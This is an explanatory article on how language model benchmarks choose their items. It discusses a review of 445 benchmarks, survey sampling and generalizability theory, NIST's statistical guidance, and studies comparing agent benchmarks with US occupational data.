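# Representative task samples instead of convenience samples in language model benchmarks

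## The recommendation and the review behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers and researchers compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or assignments, called items, with a scoring rule. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of word problems in grade-school mathematics. The model reads a problem and gives a short answer, which earns credit if it exactly matches the correct one. People take the score as evidence of a more general ability, multi-step mathematical reasoning, and hardly anyone who quotes it cares about those particular problems. The ability or behaviour that a benchmark's makers want to measure is called the phenomenon.

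Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks. Four of the reviewers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues, illustrate how a score can lack validity in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, using LinkedIn's puzzle games, where players are told they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Speed at sudoku is easy to measure but is poor evidence of intelligence. Validity can't be computed from scores alone, and *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes it as something an evaluator has to argue for with several kinds of evidence. Validity also matters to regulators, because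 the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*.

No benchmark can include every word problem a child might meet at school, so its makers pick some. The target population is all the tasks that a score is supposed to support a claim about; Bean and colleagues call it the task space. A benchmark's items are a sample from that population, whether or not its makers thought of them that way. If the sample differs systematically from the population, the score can be misleading no matter how many items the benchmark has. The third of the review's eight recommendations is therefore to "construct a representative dataset for the task".

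### How the review worked

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Three cover machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three cover natural language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract narrowed these to 2,189 papers, only 14 of them from 2018 and 2019.

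GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then screened the titles and abstracts. It removed 1,251 papers that did not present a new benchmark, 92 that needed something other than text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was something else. That left 522. To check the screening, the authors sorted 50 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and two that did not. Nine is a small sample, and the authors acknowledge that the screening may have excluded some eligible papers. Finally, 29 experts in machine learning and natural language processing reviewed the 522 papers, each reading papers in their own area, and kept 445.

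For each of these a primary reviewer filled in a long questionnaire, the codebook, on the phenomenon, the items, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer translated the answers into a short list of standard options, and the primary reviewer checked the translation. One of the questions asked how the dataset relates to the population it represents. Reviewers could tick as many of the options as applied:

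- **Convenience sampling**: the makers took a set of items that was readily accessible. The review's own illustration is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam.
- **Targeted sampling**: the makers defined a task space and chose items within it strategically. One team, for example, compiled news sources with differing opinions in order to test how well models can synthesise them.
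- **Criterion sampling**: the makers took items from a larger set according to stated rules, as when a team filtered recent machine learning articles to produce questions about the literature.
- **Random sampling**: the makers defined a task space and drew from it by chance. Here the example is a collection of informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, which models had to rewrite as academic prose.

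Strict random sampling also requires the makers to know each item's probability of selection. The codebook did not include this requirement, so its "random" category is looser than the statistical definition.

### The sampling figures

The shares below add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix methods. Just under half received a single label.

| Kind of sampling | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
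|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 39.3% or 27.0% (see below) | 12.3% |
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. In the results section, Bean and colleagues write that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, for a total of 39.3%. In the recommendation, they write that 27.0% used convenience sampling. The most likely explanation is that the recommendation repeats the figure for partial use and leaves out the benchmarks that used only convenience sampling.

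The paper has a similar inconsistency in its figures for reused data. The results section reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% draw on human exams and other existing sources. But the recommendation on reused data gives 38.2% as the share that reuses "previous benchmarks or human exams", which cannot be right if 42.6% reuse data from earlier benchmarks. The percentages in the results section are therefore the better ones to quote, including 39.3% for convenience sampling.

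The review's codebook data is published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and a count over all 445 rows would show which of the two numbers is right. The preview on that page shows only 44 benchmarks, of which 18 (41%) carry the convenience label, eight of them as their only label. That share is close to 39.3%, but it doesn't settle the question because the 44 are not a random sample of the 445. For example, 13 of them (30%) use random sampling, compared with 17.1% in the review as a whole.

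The individual entries show better than the count how hard the question was to answer. C-Eval, a set of 12,342 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, is labeled "convenience", while a Basque collection of exam questions is labeled "unknown". UDA, which tests models on financial reports and other long documents, builds on six existing datasets, and its reviewer ticked only "convenience". XSemPLR, which tests whether models can turn sentences into formal queries, builds on nine existing datasets, and its reviewer ticked only "random". Both choices are defensible, because a random draw from existing datasets is a random sample of those datasets but a convenience sample of the phenomenon, and the codebook did not specify which population to consider.

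The convenience label does not mean that a benchmark is bad work. Bean's own earlier benchmark LINGOLY, which consists of Linguistics Olympiad puzzles in rare and extinct languages, has only that label.

### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure how consistent the coding was, Bean and colleagues drew 46 papers at random and had two reviewers independently fill in the codebook for each. For questions that allowed several answers, they calculated the overlap by dividing the number of options both reviewers ticked by the number at least one ticked. If one reviewer ticked only "convenience" and the other ticked "convenience" and "targeted", the overlap is one half. The average overlap on the sampling question was 37.8%, while the mean agreement over all 30 questions was 68.1%.

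Some agreement would arise by luck, so the authors also report a chance-corrected value, the Brennan–Prediger kappa. It is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than guessing would produce:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the observed share of agreeing pairs and k is the number of possible answers. For tick-all questions, the authors counted a pair as agreeing if the overlap exceeded 0.3 and as disagreeing otherwise. That makes k = 2, so the formula becomes κ = 2P − 1. κ was 0.122 for the sampling question, compared with a mean of 0.524 over all questions, and only one question had a lower value.

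A value of 0.122 corresponds to P = 0.56. The published values for most questions fit 41 usable pairs rather than 46, so this would be 23 pairs that agreed and 18 that did not. The threshold was also lenient, because with four options, two reviewers fall below an overlap of 0.3 only if they have no option in common, or if they share just one and ticked all four between them. So in roughly four papers out of ten, two experts read the same description of a dataset and gave almost entirely different accounts of how its makers had chosen the items.

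This matters more for the headline figure than the slip between 27.0% and 39.3% does. Disagreements over single papers can cancel out in the total, but nothing in the review shows that they do, and the authors report agreement only for the sampling question as a whole, not for the convenience option. A second team coding the same 445 papers might well get a figure that matches neither. The authors list the sampling question as one where the definitions need improvement. The coding supports only the rough conclusion that benchmark makers often use whatever items are at hand, and that most do not draw items at random from a population they have defined.

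Data on where benchmark items came from support the same complaint better. Reviewers agreed on this question much more often (a kappa of 0.561), presumably because papers usually name their sources but seldom discuss their sampling. They found that 43.3% of benchmarks contain items that the authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reuse earlier benchmarks and 31.2% include items that a language model generated. An earlier benchmark was the only source for 7.7%. Reuse is not the same as convenience sampling, since a team can choose an old dataset for good reasons, but it does mean that the team inherits someone else's selection.

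A further limit is that the corpus excludes benchmarks that companies release on their own websites without peer review, papers in specialist journals, and everything published after 2024. Each paper also counts once, however many people use its benchmark. In the review's terms, the 445 papers are a criterion sample of benchmarks. The percentages describe what academic authors presented at six conferences, and they may not reflect the practices of the teams whose benchmarks developers quote today.

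### What the recommendation asks for

The first of the recommendation's three checklist points is that benchmark makers should use a sampling strategy that makes the items representative of the overall task space. Bean and colleagues suggest random sampling or stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number of items at random from each. They write that 17.1% of benchmarks do either, but the results section gives the same figure for random sampling alone, and the codebook had no separate option for stratified designs. They add that a small, well-designed dataset can have higher construct validity than a large one and cost less to run, and cite tinyBenchmarks, a study on estimating scores from few items. They also warn about synthetic items, which 47.5% of the benchmarks use to increase their size. Adding variants of the existing items to an unrepresentative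 set makes it larger but does not make it representative.

The second point is to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated datasets. Good sampling cannot fix a flawed item. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". MMLU, a widely used benchmark of knowledge, has more than 14,000 questions in 57 fields, so checking them all by hand would take a lot of work. The Stanford researchers therefore combined statistical methods with a language model to select suspicious items for human review. Stanford University (2025) reported that 84% of the questions they flagged in nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. This figure covers only the flagged questions, but it shows that widely used benchmarks still contain such flaws.

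The third point is to include items that test known sensitivities of language models. Exams for people don't need to repeat a question in five different wordings, because a student who can answer one version can usually answer the others, but a language model may not be able to. In their essay, Bean and colleagues suggest testing models with changes that rarely affect people but often affect models, such as adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem or replacing unimportant context.

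This is in some tension with the first point, because a set that represents the target population contains few rare cases, while a set built to expose weaknesses deliberately contains many. Averaging the two kinds of item together gives a score that measures neither ordinary performance nor robustness. Reporting them separately would avoid the problem, but the checklist does not include this.

### Two worked examples

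Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with convenience sampling using the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. If a team reused these problems to measure how well models solve mathematical problems in general, the test would leave out problems with awkward numbers. A model that finds the right method but makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers would score as well as one that multiplies them correctly. The score would therefore not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with.

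The example holds whether or not the newest models still have that weakness, because a benchmark built only from AIME problems could not show whether they do. Adding more items or drawing them at random from the archive of past exams would not help, because the same constraint shaped every problem in the archive. The paper presents this as an illustration and reports no experiment that changed the numbers and measured the effect.

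Another of the eight recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning as distinct from calculation, the easy numbers in the AIME problems are an advantage, because they keep arithmetic slips out of the score. But if calculation is part of the phenomenon, the problems leave out some of what they should test. Stanford AIMS Lab lists both dangers among the major threats to validity: construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the phenomenon affects the scores, and construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the phenomenon. Benchmark makers therefore have to define the phenomenon before anyone can judge whether a set of items is representative. Only 78.2% of the papers do so, and Bean and colleagues classify nearly half of those definitions as contested.

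In their discussion of GSM8K, Bean and colleagues take the opposite position, treating arithmetic as a possible confounder and proposing that models submit a mathematical expression for the scoring software to evaluate. They are largely satisfied with the choice of items and ask only for a set of reworded questions to be added. GSM8K's annotators wrote the problems from scratch, using a diverse set of starting prompts, and people tested the dataset for reliability before release. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is "a generally valid benchmark for measuring performance on grade school maths questions", but they are more cautious about reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

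GSM8K's problems were not drawn at random from a list of all grade-school problems, and no such list exists. The authors accept deliberate variety instead, so their standard is milder than the call for random or stratified sampling suggests, and closer to what the codebook calls targeted sampling. They are also concerned that models score markedly lower on a new set of similar questions. This is probably due to contamination, meaning that the published problems, or close variants of them, are in the models' training data. The problems no longer represent grade-school mathematics for a model that has already seen them, however well they did before.

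Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist. In the essay, they describe representation as usually a trade-off between completeness and cost, which forces benchmark makers to decide which kinds of generalisation to test and which to assume. In the review, they ask benchmark makers to show these decisions by including the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every point they skipped. If a paper named its target population and described how its items were selected from it, later reviewers would also have to guess less.

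## What survey sampling and test theory say about choosing items

Survey statisticians who interview a thousand people to learn about a whole country face the same problem as benchmark makers. They have argued about how to choose those people since the 1890s, and most national statistical offices now use some form of random selection for their major surveys.

A survey starts with a target population, such as all adults in Norway. Statisticians then need a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure that lets them draw members of that population, such as a national register. Each person has a selection probability, the chance of ending up in the sample. Kalton (2023) explains in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* that sampling theory works perfectly when the frame covers the whole population, every member has a known selection probability above zero, everyone in the sample responds,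 and the analysis gives more weight to people who had a smaller chance of selection. Kalton acknowledges that real surveys don't fully meet these conditions, because sampling frames leave people out and many people don't respond.

Most benchmarks lack an adequate sampling frame, since few of those in Bean and colleagues' review drew items at random from a population their makers had defined. Discarding sampled tasks can also cause a problem similar to survey nonresponse. If a team samples real tasks and then drops those without a checkable answer, only tasks that are easy to grade remain, and models may do better on those than on the rest.

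### Why Neyman preferred random samples

In 1926 a commission of the International Statistical Institute treated random and purposive selection as equally acceptable ways to sample. In purposive selection, the statistician picks units that together resemble the population in some known respects. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani used this method that year, when they had to save part of the 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They kept 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, matched the national averages.

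The result disappointed them because, although the seven averages matched, the averages of other characteristics often did not, and the spread of values was wrong even for some of the seven. Neyman (1934) explained why in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Matching districts on birth rate gives a good estimate of income only if the relationship between the two is linear. Neyman plotted them for all the districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. A statistician also can't check such an assumption without the full data, which the sample is supposed to make unnecessary.

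Neyman recommended stratified random sampling instead. The statistician combines the results from the groups, called strata, according to their shares of the population:

estimate = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + … + Wₖȳₖ

Here W is a group's share and ȳ is the average score of the members drawn from it. The formula needs no assumption about how the groups differ, as long as the sample includes every group. The variation within each group also indicates how large the error is likely to be. Neyman reserved the word "representative" for methods whose accuracy can be stated in this way "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied". A purposive sample can still be excellent, but Neyman attributed that to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

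On this definition, readers need to know how a benchmark's makers chose its items to tell whether it is representative, and reading the items is not enough. Bean's reviewers often could not work out how the makers had chosen them.

Neyman also objected to the size of the Italian districts, some of which had about a million inhabitants. Sampling a few huge units instead of many small ones is like placing one £100 bet instead of a hundred £1 bets. Benchmarks that merge existing datasets run the same risk. A benchmark that combines nine datasets may have thousands of items, but if the items within each dataset resemble one another, it is closer to a sample of nine.

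According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, later statisticians combined random selection with matching the sample to known characteristics of the population, and European agencies, especially in France, now use the combined method for business surveys. A benchmark team could likewise draw tasks at random while keeping the mix of topics and lengths in line with what it knows about the task population.

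### How a skewed mix misleads

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 50% of other office tasks. A team builds a 500-item benchmark to measure performance on office work in general. Programming problems are easy to collect and grade, so the team uses far too many of them.

| | Model's score | Share of benchmark | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90% | 80% (400 items) | 10% |
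| Other work | 50% | 20% (100 items) | 90% |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The true figure for office work is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 3.4 points, so the team would report a score between roughly 79% and 85%. With 5,000 items in the same mix, the margin would shrink to 1.1 points, but the score would still be 28 points too high.

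Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error. It holds for any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between selection and score. To calculate it, one would give each task in the population a 1 if it is in the benchmark and a 0 if it isn't, and correlate these values with the model's scores on the tasks.

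If the population in the example has 100,000 tasks, f is 0.005 and the square root is about 14.1. With σ at about 0.5, an error of 28 points corresponds to a ρ of 0.04, whereas a random draw from this population would typically give a ρ of about 0.003. The larger ρ makes the 500 items about as accurate as three tasks drawn at random, even though most researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.04.

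The square root also grows as the population gets larger relative to the sample. A general benchmark must stand for far more than 100,000 tasks, so an even weaker correlation would cause the same error. In Meng's example, survey data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

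Because ρ depends on the model's scores, the same benchmark can be badly biased for one model and accurate for another. A second model that succeeds at 70% of both kinds of task would score 70% on both the benchmark and office work, whatever the mix. The benchmark would put it 12 points behind the first model, although it is 16 points better at office work. A skewed choice of items can therefore reverse a ranking, so it matters even to people who use benchmarks only to compare models.

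### What reweighting can repair

The team can correct its estimate without writing any new items. If it knows that programming is 10% of the work, it can put the two group scores into the stratified formula and get 54%. The margin of error widens from 3.4 to 8.8 points, however, because the 100 non-programming items now carry nine-tenths of the weight. If the team had drawn 500 items in the right proportions, the margin would have been 4.2 points.

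The correction works only if the items within each group are themselves representative. Suppose the 100 non-programming items came from exams, and the model's real success rate on non-programming work is 30% rather than 50%. The reweighted score is still 54%, but the true figure is 36%. Changing the weights of the two groups cannot correct this error, because it comes from the choice of items within the non-programming group.

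The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll shows the same limit. The American magazine mailed questionnaires to ten million people whose names came from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter rolls. About two million replied, and 57% of them favoured Alf Landon for president, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Kalton recounts that two statisticians later reweighted the replies by how respondents said they had voted in 1932. The new estimate had the right winner but still put Roosevelt's share far below his actual vote. Presumably the people who replied differed from those who didn't, even among people who had voted the same way in 1932.

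### Items as draws from a universe

Psychologists developed a similar approach by starting with existing tests and asking how much a person's score would change with different questions or a different examiner. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to answer this. It treats the items in a test as draws from a universe of items that the tester would have accepted equally well, and splits the variation in scores by source.

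With models as the test takers, some of the variation comes from stable differences between models and some from items that are harder for every model. A third part comes from interaction: one model does unusually well on certain items and another on different ones. Items that are hard for everyone don't affect a comparison, but interaction does, because a new set of items would favour different models. In the simplest design the generalizability coefficient is

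G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(interaction) / n)

where n is the number of items and the interaction term includes random noise. G is 1 if a new set of items would leave the differences between models unchanged, and 0 if the differences are entirely due to the choice of items.

Adding items raises G towards 1, but it reduces only the error that averages out across items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows this for benchmarks where a language model judge scores each answer. With a single judge, the judge's bias towards particular systems stays in the scores however many items the benchmark has. For MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, G could not exceed 0.798 with one judge, even when Anand included only current judge models. The same algebra applies to the choice of benchmark. If models rank differently on different benchmarks, adding items to one benchmark cannot show how they would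 compare on the others.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that organises a model's work into several steps or calls. The generalizability analysis used only five of the models because the sixth had no valid results for one benchmark. The generalizability coefficient, G, for an overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of random variance, at 58.8%.

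The study has 60,112 scored answers, but the interval still covers almost the whole possible range. For this question, the sample is five models and four benchmarks, much as the Italian sample was 29 districts. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to only 0.51.

It would be a mistake to quote 0.251 as the reliability of safety benchmarks in general. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and running the analysis on the data before exclusions lowers it to zero. The four benchmarks also measure different things, so the low value may mean that a model can be unbiased and sycophantic at once. If so, a larger sample of benchmarks would give a more stable average, but that average would still combine separate properties. Gringras's advice to report results separately for each benchmark and scaffold is sound whether or not this explains the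 low value.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the idea of a universe of items into its guidance on AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators usually report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all potential questions similar to those.

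Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. If the model in the office example always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 82%. Its generalized accuracy has a 3.4-point margin of error because the team could have ended up with a different 500 questions. Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond, even without good evidence that it would win on a new set of similar questions.

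To narrow the wider intervals, the NIST team used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each language model. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid logic. On the table task, their results were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. Repeating the same questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which an evaluator would need new questions to improve.

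None of this corrects a skewed choice of items. Generalized accuracy refers to a population of "similar questions", and only the benchmark itself indicates what counts as similar. If 80% of the benchmark is programming, 80% of the similar questions are too, so generalized accuracy in the example is 82%, not the 54% that the team wanted to know. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) make the same distinction in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. If the items are independent of the models, come from a single distribution and are numerous enough, a score supports a claim about that distribution. Any claim about a broader task needs separate evidence.

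### The objection that no population of items exists

Everything so far assumes that there is a population to sample from. But nobody can say what share of reasoning tasks are syllogisms, or list all reasoning tasks the way statisticians can list the districts of Italy. The psychologist Jane Loevinger raised this objection to psychological testing in 1965. She argued that a population needs some principle by which its members could at least be indexed, and that test items have none, since people write them as needed. If she is right, the phrase "a random sample of reasoning tasks" has no meaning, and benchmark makers cannot draw such a sample.

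The objection seems correct for a word as broad as "reasoning", but it doesn't apply to every benchmark, because a frame can be a procedure as well as a list. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and a computer can sample them at random without anyone writing them down. The requests that a company's support desk received last year are also a real population, and so are the tasks in an occupational database, if one accepts its categories. Narrowing the population makes sampling possible, but it also narrows what the score is evidence for. A score on last year's support requests is evidence about that company's support work and perhaps similar work elsewhere.

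Benchmark makers who want to make a broader claim can write a test blueprint, a plan that divides the subject into parts and fixes how many items each part gets. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests that a test of scientific reasoning should cover forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting data, statistical inference and causal reasoning. Experts judge whether the parts cover the subject. In survey terms this is quota sampling, in which interviewers must find a set number of men over 35 and a set number of women under 35 but may choose the individuals themselves. Quotas prevent gross imbalances like the one in the office example. They don't provide a margin of error in Neyman's sense, because the item writers choose what goes into each part. The size of each part is also a judgement that other experts might dispute.

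*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) treats representative sampling as only one part of validity. A nomological network is a theory that defines an ability by its relations to other abilities and to things one can observe. Freiesleben borrows such a network from research on human intelligence, where reasoning is a weighted combination of narrower tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the scores, and check whether the combined score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

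This gives "reasoning" a definite meaning, which a list of items doesn't. Freiesleben acknowledges that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, and that when the correlations aren't as expected, either the theory or the benchmarks could be wrong. Each narrow benchmark also still needs representative items, and somebody still has to choose the weights. Correlations can show that models come out in the expected order even when the percentages are wrong. If every model were 28 points worse at office work than on the benchmark, the correlation between the two would be perfect.

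How much sampling theory a benchmark needs depends on the claim it is used to support. Claiming that a model can do 54% of the work requires a defined population of tasks and a way to draw from it. The claim that one model reasons better than another depends more on theory and on agreement between different tests, and a percentage attached to it means little outside the benchmark.

### When to sample unevenly on purpose

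A sample can be representative without matching the population's proportions. Neyman showed that the most precise estimate comes from taking more members from groups that are large or vary a lot, and fewer from groups whose members are alike. He advised keeping to the population's proportions when the investigator doesn't know in advance how people will use the sample, because a wrong adjustment can make the estimate less precise than no adjustment.

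The best reason to over-represent some kinds of questions in a benchmark is to measure rare failures. Suppose 1% of the questions to a medical assistant involve an emergency. A random sample of 500 questions would include about five emergencies, far too few to measure how often the assistant gets them wrong. If the team building the benchmark instead draws 250 emergencies and 250 routine questions, and the assistant fails on 20% of the emergencies, the team can estimate that failure rate to within about five percentage points.

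The unweighted failure rate on this benchmark is 12%, which doesn't reflect any real mix of questions. To estimate the failure rate in the population, the team weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. If the population has 100,000 questions, including 1,000 emergencies, the team drew one in four emergencies and one in 396 routine questions, so each sampled emergency counts as four questions and each sampled routine question counts as 396. The weighted failure rate is 4.2%. Its margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of the same size, but this loss of precision is small relative to the value of learning something about emergencies.

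The weights are valid only if the team drew the emergencies at random from a list. Many safety benchmarks contain items that their makers picked or wrote because some model failed on them. Such items can prove that a failure is possible and help developers fix it. But they have no selection probability, so no weighting can turn their failure rate into an estimate of how often users will encounter a failure.

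## Studies that compare benchmarks with inventories of real work

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes about a thousand occupations. For each one, it lists the tasks that workers perform and rates how important and how frequent they are. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 task statements in a recent version. A typical one, for accountants, is to prepare adjusting journal entries. O\*NET also lists 41 general activities, such as getting information, that recur across occupations. O\*NET uses the same occupation codes as the government's labour statistics, so researchers can match each occupation to its wages and number of workers.

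A taxonomy like this can stand in for part of a sampling frame. Together with the labour statistics, it supplies the groups and population shares that the stratified estimate needs. It doesn't supply the members of each group, because nobody has a list of, for example, all the journal entries that accountants prepare. A benchmark team can draw occupations or task statements at random from O\*NET but still has to find or write the items.

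Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford researchers released in 2022, was an early attempt to design a benchmark by starting from possible uses instead of available datasets. The researchers described a range of possible scenarios, chose some to test, and stated what was missing, such as question answering in neglected English dialects. They did not report how often each scenario occurs, so readers could not tell how much real use the benchmark missed.

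### How agent benchmarks compare with the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 items in total, to O\*NET. It includes only benchmarks that test agents (AI systems that work in several steps in an environment such as a web browser) and have at least some items that resemble real work.

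The team used two taxonomies. One divides work into 23 domains, such as management and legal work, and then into occupations and their tasks. The other's lowest level is O\*NET's 41 general activities, which the team calls skills. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, received each item with the taxonomy and named every category that applied.

To save money, the team mapped only 10,288 of the items. They sampled large benchmarks in batches of five items until new batches added hardly any new categories, which usually meant a sample of 300. This method can miss rare categories. If one item in 500 involves legal work, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. The sampling also changes the benchmarks' shares of the total, since the largest has 20,020 items but contributed only 860.

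Two people then checked the model's choices for 90 randomly drawn items. The paper reports agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. According to its appendix, however, three graduate students checked 20 items from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. Agreement in either account is high enough for broad comparisons, but an error rate near 10% makes the figures for very small categories uncertain.

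Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that contain at least one benchmark item. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 domains (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). These figures count whole domains and skills, so they don't measure coverage of the hundreds of occupations within the domains.

The items cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of items and legal work for 0.3%, although the team classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The dominant skills are getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the team weights each occupation by the skill's importance to it. Very few items involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

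Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, because benchmark makers favour work with clear written instructions and results that are easy to verify. Bean's review likewise found that many teams use whatever items are at hand, though neither study asked the makers for their reasons. Wang and colleagues accept that the emphasis on programming can be defended because software can do many other kinds of work, but they argue that programming benchmarks miss much of what is specific to other fields. They also note that many of the neglected domains have plenty of simpler, single-step benchmarks, which their study left out.

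### Coverage and representativeness

One item is enough to cover a category. Thirteen items, one for each domain, would reach the same 56.5% coverage as the 43 benchmarks. The skewed office benchmark in the previous section contains both programming and other work, so its coverage is 100% even though its score is 28 points too high.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compared how people and AI agents carry out 16 tasks. The researchers identified five broad skills that 287 occupations share, including writing and data analysis, and chose tasks that use them. They estimated that the tasks represent these occupations and 71.9% of the daily work in them. That figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of the work involves those skills, but a success rate on 16 tasks is a poor estimate for 287 occupations. Even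 if the tasks had been chosen at random, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

Measured coverage also depends on how researchers match benchmarks to work activities. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 activities according to what each benchmark primarily measures, and found none for physical and managerial activities. The study of 43 agent benchmarks found at least one item for 35 of the 41 activities, partly because it classified individual items and let each count towards several activities.

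### Benchmarks built from a frame

To build OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The language model GPT-4o labeled every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

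Workers in these occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, then wrote the tasks. They based each one on their own past work and matched it to an O\*NET task, which helped the team cover a broad range of work. Other experts rated how representative the tasks were, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

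The paper describes no random draw at any of these stages. The team chose sectors and occupations by fixed rules that others could repeat, but the tasks depend on the experts' judgement about their own work. The experts needed a record of promotion and professional recognition, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs and Google, so their tasks may not be typical of their professions. The team also left out tasks that require personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The remaining tasks are self-contained digital work in large or well-paid occupations. The abstract of the 2025 paper uses the phrase "real-world economically valuable tasks". In the conference version, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) narrow this to "knowledge-work tasks", which describes the benchmark better.

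In the 2025 tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders rated as good as or better than a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons on the public tasks. This average gives all 44 occupations the same weight, however many people work in them. A reader could reweight it by employment, but five tasks per occupation are too few for a reliable result on each one. Even if the tasks were drawn at random, the margin of error for an occupation would be about 44 percentage points. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade every answer, which reduces the noise in the results for those five tasks but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

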